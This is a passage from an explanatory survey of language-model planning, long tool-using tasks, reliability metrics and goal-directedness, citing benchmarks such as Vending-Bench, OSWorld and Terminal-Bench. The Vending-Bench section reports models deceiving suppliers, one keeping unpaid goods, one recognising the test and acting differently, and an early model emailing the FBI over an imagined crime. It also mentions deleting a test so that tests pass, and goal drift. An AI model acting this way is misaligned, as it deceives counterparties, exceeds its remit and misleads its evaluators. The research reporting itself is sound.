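| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini's overall lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, which mostly require repeating the same pattern of actions. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu leads Gemini by 181 tasks to 156. Choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks. These results therefore support the claim that the models rival classical planners, but not that they surpass them.

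The last column concerns a possible flaw in the disguise. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised the domain from its structure alone. For example, it identified Sokoban as a game about pushing boxes around a grid, and may then have used what it remembered about that game. But it never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and in those four domains it solved only 7 fewer tasks with the disguise than without it, the same drop as in the four it recognised. Memory of the domains therefore can't explain most of its success. Differences within a single domain are too noisy to mean much, since Gemini did better on Transport with the disguise.

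Some of the plans were very long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 found for the elevator problem. A system that never corrected its errors would need an error rate of about 0.04% per step to complete that many steps half of the time. GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors in long outputs inevitably accumulate. However, an elevator can serve its passengers in almost any order, so the problem is much more forgiving than the Tower of Hanoi.

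Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, even one with unnecessary steps. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, even if some blocks were already in the right place. The study did not test optimal planning, which requires the shortest plan. The researchers say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at this. Classical planners also need far less computing power, typically solving these tasks within seconds on a single processor core. DeepSeek-R1, one of the weaker models in the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Gemini sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a disguised task.

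For problems whose rules are fully specified, these results refute Kambhampati's claim that language models cannot plan on their own. But a model that finds valid plans may still be unable to detect when no plan exists, which a planner also needs to do.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities behind the scores. They gave 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions from ACPBench-Hard, a more difficult version of the planning questions described earlier. They then compared statistical models of which questions each language model got right. The best balance of accuracy and simplicity came from

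P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands, and σ converts each difference θ − b into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, a strength in one ability can't make up for a weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on the first part and a 20% chance on the second answers correctly 19% of the time.

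Huang and colleagues interpret the first ability as judging single steps, such as whether the truck can load the package now and what will change if it does. The second involves judging what is possible, such as whether the package can ever reach London, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on the first but hardly on the second. Even giving models files to record visited states and dead ends seldom helped. The weakness resembles o1-preview's tendency to write plans for impossible goals, and it would matter for an agent that has to notice when it lacks the permissions for a job. It remains uncertain whether models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro share it.

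### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

These tests all cover plans that a model writes down. A model might also plan without writing the plan down, within the computation that produces each token. Rhyming couplets are convenient for studying this because the second line has to end in a rhyme, and its earlier words have to lead up to that rhyme.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which the researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to particular ideas. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

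An active feature might not influence what the model writes, so the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from another poem. This changed the model's choice of last word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time, and the rest of the line changed to suit it. This is good evidence that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

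*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) distinguishes two parts of planning in language models. In forward planning, the model's internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that come before. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a" in such sentences, but the one with 14 billion parameters usually chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for the planned word made it choose "an" less often.

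The same models planned much less in couplets, where they prepared the rhyme but showed little sign of choosing earlier words to lead up to it. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words they wrote before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

Other experiments suggest that whether a model uses such a plan depends on more than its size. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) copied a model's internal state at the line break of one poem into the same model while it was completing a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines then ended with the copied rhyme. The copying had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, although a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from their state at the line break. Those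 models still relied on the last word of the first line when they reached the end of the second. In a similar test by Jacopin on models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied.

*What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. That paper looks for information about the rhyme anywhere at the end of the first line, including at the rhyming word itself, while Ma and Rui test whether the model has carried that information forward to the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that even a single small model, Gemma 2 2B, planned on some short programming tasks and improvised on others, with no clear pattern, and that it sometimes planned towards a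 wrong answer. Both the base model and the version tuned to follow instructions could plan, so at least some of this ability comes from pretraining.

Hanna and Ameisen hypothesize that pretraining may do little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from the true text, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistakes. The rhyme experiments show that a system can write one token at a time and still prepare for a later one. But they involve only a few words, so they reveal little about how Gemini used long written reasoning to find plans of several hundred steps.

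### Planning without all the facts

A PDDL problem includes everything the planner needs to know, and nothing changes unless the planner acts. A person planning a trip has to find out which trains run and which museums are open, and may have to start again when a flight sells out. Many of the person's wishes are also soft constraints, such as a preference for a quiet hotel that they might give up to save an hour's travel.

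*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the source of two of Yandex's agent tests, addresses the problem of missing information. The benchmark, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent uses nine tools to search databases with an average of 7,708 records and then writes a schedule with times and costs. The request doesn't mention every obstacle, so the agent may discover that an attraction is closed on the planned day or that a flight has few seats left. In the shopping tasks, a coupon may make a more expensive product the cheaper choice. Each task has exactly one best solution.

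The table shows how often three models got everything right, with and without reasoning before they acted.

| Model | Travel, without reasoning | Travel, with reasoning | Shopping, without reasoning | Shopping, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 43.5% |

GPT-5.2 had the best average, 44.6%. Only 35% of its travel plans were perfect, but they met all of the user's stated wishes 83.3% of the time and passed an average of 88.5% of eight feasibility checks, such as opening hours and correct costs. If failures were independent, about 31% of plans would be perfect (0.885⁸ × 0.833), which is close to the actual result. The low score therefore seems to come from many small risks of error rather than a general inability to plan trips, which suggests that checking the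 finished plan would help a good deal.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents often failed to do this. Even the best ones sometimes left out a necessary search, and they were worse at noticing obstacles in the databases than at meeting wishes stated in the request. When one part of a plan failed, they often didn't go back and revise the parts that depended on it.

DeepPlanning covers only some of what PDDL leaves out. It counts each preference as either met or not met, so an agent never has to weigh noise against travel time. The databases also stay the same throughout a task, so a flight never sells out after the agent has chosen it.

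## Can they carry out long tasks with tools?

An agent with a good plan can still fail by making one serious mistake while carrying it out, and a longer task gives it more chances to do so. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to a success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

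n = ln s / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps for a 50% chance of success | Steps for an 80% chance | Steps for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

This is LeCun's argument about compounding errors, applied to actions instead of tokens. The last column shows that if an agent must be dependable, even 99.9% accuracy is enough for only ten steps. But an agent with a tenth of the error rate can complete tasks ten times as long. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and conclude that such tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

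The formula holds only if the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but the agent notices and undoes nine out of ten of these errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69, not counting the steps spent on repairs.

The formula also holds only if the steps are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts. Dependence can also make matters worse if one error makes the next more likely.

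### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first.

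All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no more knowledge or insight than the smaller ones had.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just the result of earlier errors carrying over into later totals. The cause might have been the growing length of the conversation or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong.

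Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. A plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner, so a model given a history full of mistakes is likely to make another.

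Reasoning before answering removed the effect. The reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed rather than to continue the text. It may also be because the set-up deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned from scratch at each turn.

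Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add seven numbers at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, added more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet added 432 and GPT-5 added 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per number. These models are from 2025, so current ones can probably do more.

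Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, where several actions may be reasonable, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating an earlier mistake or building on it. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake only because it can't find an alternative.

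Telling models to check their own work did not reliably help. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recalculate the earlier total in each turn, the Gemma models improved at first but filled their context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. A coding agent has an advantage because failed tests reveal errors it would not have found by rereading its work.

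### A million moves without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments described earlier, models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

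Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes that position to the next call. No call includes the history of the puzzle, so earlier mistakes can't influence the model through its context.

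The software also has the model answer each question several times, and accepts a move once it has k more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one likely wrong answer, the chance of getting all n moves right is

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

A model that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of finishing if it gives one answer per move. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so long tasks don't need many more votes per move than short ones.

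Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen positions, it got no position wrong both times. But in the full experiment some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers were more likely to be wrong and their errors tended to coincide.

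In this setup, the model only had to read a position, apply a written rule once and write down the new position. People had chosen the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the software kept track of progress and counted the votes. The result refutes the claim that a system built on a language model must fail after enough steps, but it is not evidence that a model can manage a long task by itself.

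The method would also be hard to apply to most agent work. MAKER counts two votes as the same only if they match exactly, but two good fixes to a program seldom do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether answers are equivalent. A harder problem is dividing an unfamiliar task into steps that a model usually gets right. This matters because when the most common answer to a step is wrong, voting makes the error more likely.

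Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only slightly on their adding task. The likely difference is that their model cast all its votes after reading the same history, including the same mistakes.

### What a tool call demands

A tool call, unlike a move in the Tower of Hanoi, can return something the agent didn't expect. For example, a passenger might ask an airline's customer service agent to cancel a flight and give a refund. The agent first has to choose a tool, and should look up the booking before it cancels anything. It then has to fill in the tool's arguments. The booking number is in the passenger's message, but the agent must work out the refund from the fare and the airline's rules. It also has to read the result carefully, because the booking may include a second passenger who still wants to fly.

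Finally, the agent has to recover when a tool fails. It can safely rerun a search that times out, but if the refund tool times out, it should check whether the payment went through before trying again, or it may pay the passenger twice.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with such disturbances. It used GAIA, whose tasks require web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, the predecessor of Tau2, in which an agent serves simulated customers. In one test, tools failed at random with a probability of 20%. In others, the researchers changed the names and formats in the tools' interfaces or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning.

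Most models did about as well with failing or altered tools as with normal ones. Rewording the instructions lowered performance more, by an amount that varied widely between models. In τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, according to a language model that reviewed the transcripts. Agents were thus better at handling technical faults than at understanding what a person wanted and entering the right number. However, the faults were fairly ordinary, and the researchers note that they cover only some of what an agent encounters in practice.

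### Terminals and desktops

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a technical job, such as repairing a database, training a model or writing a formal proof. Its tasks have become much harder. Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, passed 83.8% of version 2.1 but only 33.8% of version 3.0, which the Terminal-Bench team released in July 2026. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, each with an eight-hour limit.

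According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code solved 64.8% of these tasks, and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex solved 58.2%. Snorkel AI also reports that a system called Copilot Fusion leads on version 4.1 with 71.2%, ahead of Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8% each. The leaderboard includes no human score.

Some of the improvement since July comes from changes to the test. Fable 5 went from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, even though the Terminal-Bench team had removed tasks that all the latest models could solve. The team had also repaired faulty tasks and adjusted the time and computing power that agents get, so some of Fable 5's earlier failures were probably not due to the model.

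These comparisons are also harder because each company's model usually runs in that company's own scaffold. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) runs every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra 87.3%, but this older version of the benchmark is now too easy to distinguish the best models.

OSWorld instead tests how well a model can use ordinary desktop programs through the screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Fable 5 as completing 86.0% of the tasks in the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, within 100 steps. It worked without a text description of the screen and without running code. The human score is 72.4%, according to gentic.news, but that figure comes from the original OSWorld. XLANG, the group behind the benchmark, has since addressed more than 300 problems in it, so people might do better on the corrected tasks.

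These tasks take only about 30 actions each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces them with longer ones, most of which require carrying information from one program to another. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. In Snorkel AI's listing, Claude Opus 5 got the most tasks fully correct, at 44.3% within 500 steps.

Although the success rate falls from 86% to 44%, the agents appear to make fewer fatal errors per action on the long tasks, perhaps because they have more opportunities for repair. A success rate of 86% over 30 actions corresponds to one fatal error in about 200 actions. At that rate, an agent would complete only about 20% of tasks with 318 actions, rather than the observed 44%. This is only a rough check, because the two scores come from different models and the numbers of actions are averages.

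Models also come close to finishing many of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks they fail. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% when partly finished tasks earn partial credit, but 41.7% when only perfect results count. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading for this run, so these two figures are comparable only with each other, not with other models' scores. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, again with partial credit, at about 40 minutes per task.

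### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs it to get them right every day, so pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, is of little use to it. Researchers instead use pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@8 of almost 100% and a pass^8 of 43%. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. The gap between them depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. If an agent always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and never the other ten, both measures stay at 90%.

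Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a system for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, an average success rate of 92%. It solved 20 tasks at least once, so its pass@3 is 95%. Three of its five failures must therefore have been on the one task it never solved. The other two were on one or two tasks, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks all three times, and its pass^3 is either 86% or 90%. If every task had the same 92% success rate, pass^3 would be about 78%.

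Rabanser and colleagues made a broader study of reliability, with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each task five times. They measured how consistent its results were with

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The overall reliability score combines consistency with resistance to the disturbances described above and with how well the model's stated confidence matched its results.

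They found that this score improved only a little in 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their attempts had failed.

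The score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so it doesn't show that agents fail nearly as often as they did in 2024. A model that fails every task counts as perfectly consistent, and one that starts to solve some of them loses points. An agent also loses points for reaching the same correct result by different routes, which matters to an auditor but not to most users. It remains important, though, that a model which can solve a task often fails to solve it again under the same conditions.

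How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure does. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that an average success rate counts them all equally. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if a person approves its work but unacceptable otherwise.

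### When the context fills up

When a long task fills the context, the scaffold may summarise the conversation, as Codex does, or drop the oldest messages. It may also give the model files for keeping notes.

A model's notes can become outdated, and they help only if the model writes down what it will need and later reads them. Some models benefit from notes more than others. In a test by Anthropic with the card game Slay the Spire, access to files for notes improved the play of Claude Fable 5 three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8, according to besthub.dev's *Claude Fable 5 Real-World Test Shows Bigger Lead on Complex Tasks*.

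Removing earlier turns can also help. In the adding task, models stayed accurate for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the most recent turns, because they saw fewer of their old mistakes. They could do without the earlier turns because the latest total contained everything they needed. But an agent repairing software may need to recall a decision it made several hours earlier, and a summary that includes that decision may also carry over an old mistake.

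### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can keep a simulated vending machine business going by ordering goods, setting prices and restocking the machine. These tasks are simple, but early models often did worse as time went on. In one run, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by imagining a cybercrime and emailing the FBI.

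In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, but the context holds only 69,000 tokens. So at the end of the year, the model can see only about a thousandth of what it has written. It has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders to make up for this.

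The table compares each model's final balance on Vending-Bench with its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The balances are averages over five or six runs, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 58.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 37.6% |
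| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 64.8% |

All five models made a good profit, so they kept the business running for a year despite the small context. But the model that did best at technical work earned the least, and less than its predecessor. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the table suggests that the two tests require different abilities. The models also have much room to improve, since Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a good strategy would bring in roughly $63,000.

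The final balance doesn't show why one agent earned more than another, a weakness of such tests that *AutoVend* (2026) also notes. Honesty may partly explain the differences in earnings. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived their suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Results may also depend partly on whether the model treats the business as real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, came only twelfth in November 2026. It recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were justified, because the test does include dishonest suppliers.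 But an agent that doubts whether its customers exist may not run the business as well as it could, so its twelfth place is weak evidence of what it can do.

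## Do they pursue goals?

The agents in Vending-Bench spent thousands of messages trying to make money because the prompt told them to. People disagree about whether such a system has a goal or only writes what someone with that goal would write. The answer doesn't change how competent an agent is, but it may affect what the agent is inclined to do when its instructions conflict or don't cover a case.

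### Whose goal is it?

Sutton's objection to language models rests on a demanding idea of a goal. In his interview with Patel, he endorsed John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He argued that without a goal, no action is better than another. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing, and because a model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. To satisfy Sutton, a system would therefore have to act, receive a reward that depends on the consequences, and change its behaviour as a result.

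Agentic reinforcement learning goes a good part of the way toward giving models a goal, because the reward depends on what their actions achieve. Sutton conceded a similar point about mathematics, where he said that models "are in some way given that goal to find the proof". But training normally stops before people use the model, and a deployed agent gets no reward and doesn't update its parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore addresses his complaint that there is no standard of success, but not his complaint that the model doesn't learn on the job. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that McCarthy's definition doesn't require the goals to be the agent's own, since a servant could be intelligent. Most language-model agents are like that servant, because they take their goals from a prompt.

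In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) takes another view, arguing that models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and that these inferences shape what the model writes much as a person's intentions shape what they say. For example, if a letter to an airline begins with a complaint about a cancelled flight, predicting the next sentence well depends on inferring that the writer wants a refund. Researchers could support this view by finding a representation of the author's goal inside the model and showing that changing it changes the text.

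Some researchers go further and describe a base model as a simulator. It can continue a text about a character with any goal, or about something without goals, such as the weather. The goals belong to the characters, and the model would just as readily write a scene in which the hero fails. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, calls this role play. In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander retells the story of a user who got a poor answer from an early GPT model, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a good one. On this view, the model's first response was a continuation of a text that contained the question, not an attempt to answer it.

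Alexander argues that rewarding and punishing the model narrows it to a single character, the helpful assistant. Reinforcement learning on outcomes should narrow it further, to a character who succeeds, because the model gets no reward when its character fails, even if failure would suit the story. If nearly every prompt produces the same character, and that character works around obstacles, it makes little practical difference whether the goal belongs to the character or to the model.

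The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. On this view, the best evidence is how the system acts in new situations where reaching the goal requires different actions from the ones it practised. Reinforcement learning on outcomes should make ascribing a goal more useful for prediction, since it rewards many different sequences of actions that reach the same result.

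Several goals may predict the same behaviour, which is a difficulty for Dennett's view. In the web shop example, "fix the bug" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same actions until the agent has a chance to delete a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong objective may look helpful, because helpful behaviour serves that objective too. Still, Dennett's view is the easiest of the views to turn into a measurement.

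### How well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer with no idea of its goal gives each direction a probability of 50%. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes errs can give 80% to the side with the cheese. The measure is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual choice:

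0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for a single choice between two options. The maximum grows with the number of choices, because a longer record can provide more evidence of a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't influence. This agrees with Sutton about pretraining, since the model's predictions don't affect the text it is trained on. More strangely, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its choices just as well.

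To apply the formula, researchers need candidate goals, a list of possible actions and a model of what each action leads to. They can write these down for a mouse on a grid, but doing so is barely feasible for an agent that can type any command into a terminal.

### Using the abilities one has

A score of 0.19 doesn't show why the mouse misses the cheese one time in five. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may have a good one and not make full use of it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, count only the second as a lack of goal-directedness. They define

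GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

where R_actual is the system's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_full is the result to expect if the system used all its relevant abilities. The table applies both measures to five mice.

| How often the mouse can smell the right side | How often it goes there | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
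| 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | −1.00 |

Finding R_full is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into subtasks, tested each model on the subtasks separately, and simulated how well it would do on the whole task with the same skill. In one task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. The simulation adds errors of that size to the true heights, picks the two blocks with the largest resulting heights, and records the true height of the tower they make.

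Suppose the blocks are 8, 9 and 10 centimetres high. When estimating height is its whole task, the model averages four readings of each block, which halves the error. When it has to build a tower, it takes only one reading of each. Two random blocks make a tower of 18 centimetres on average. One reading of each block gives an average of about 18.73 centimetres, and four readings give 18.95. The model's goal-directedness is then

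GD = (18.73 − 18) / (18.95 − 18) ≈ 0.77

The best possible tower is 19 centimetres, but the model loses nothing for the last 0.05, which is beyond its measuring ability.

In the other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height, build such towers while the environment randomly altered 20% of the actions and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, running each 30 times on each task with each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the maximum. According to *GDM paper*, a forum post about the results, the top two scored over 95% and GPT-4 over 70%. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to a given design, but when they also had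 to choose the design, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their scores.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. A long context can't fully explain such lapses, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still worse than its abilities allowed.

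A model could still score low on this measure for reasons other than weak goal-directedness. It may be bad at combining subtasks, although judging from the logs, the models nearly always seem to have had the right approach. Developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring carefully. And since the best models of early 2025 already scored near the maximum, the test can't show whether later ones are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results are only weak evidence about the kind of model that most agents now use.

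### Goals that drift

The block tasks are short, and an agent that starts with the right goal may lose it over a longer run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, to tell the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured the other aim but did not order it to change. No stock served both aims. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

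With a prompt that only stated the goal, the four models ended with scores of 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A prompt that told them to ignore everything else nearly eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a fund manager is normally expected to listen to the fund's stakeholders.

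Drift was harder to prevent when the agent had to switch goals. In another version, it first pursued profit as a temporary goal and had to notice when the fund was large enough to return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase lasted 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones they should have avoided.

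To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length. This produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the instructions was not the main problem. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Such copying would resemble the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in their adding task.

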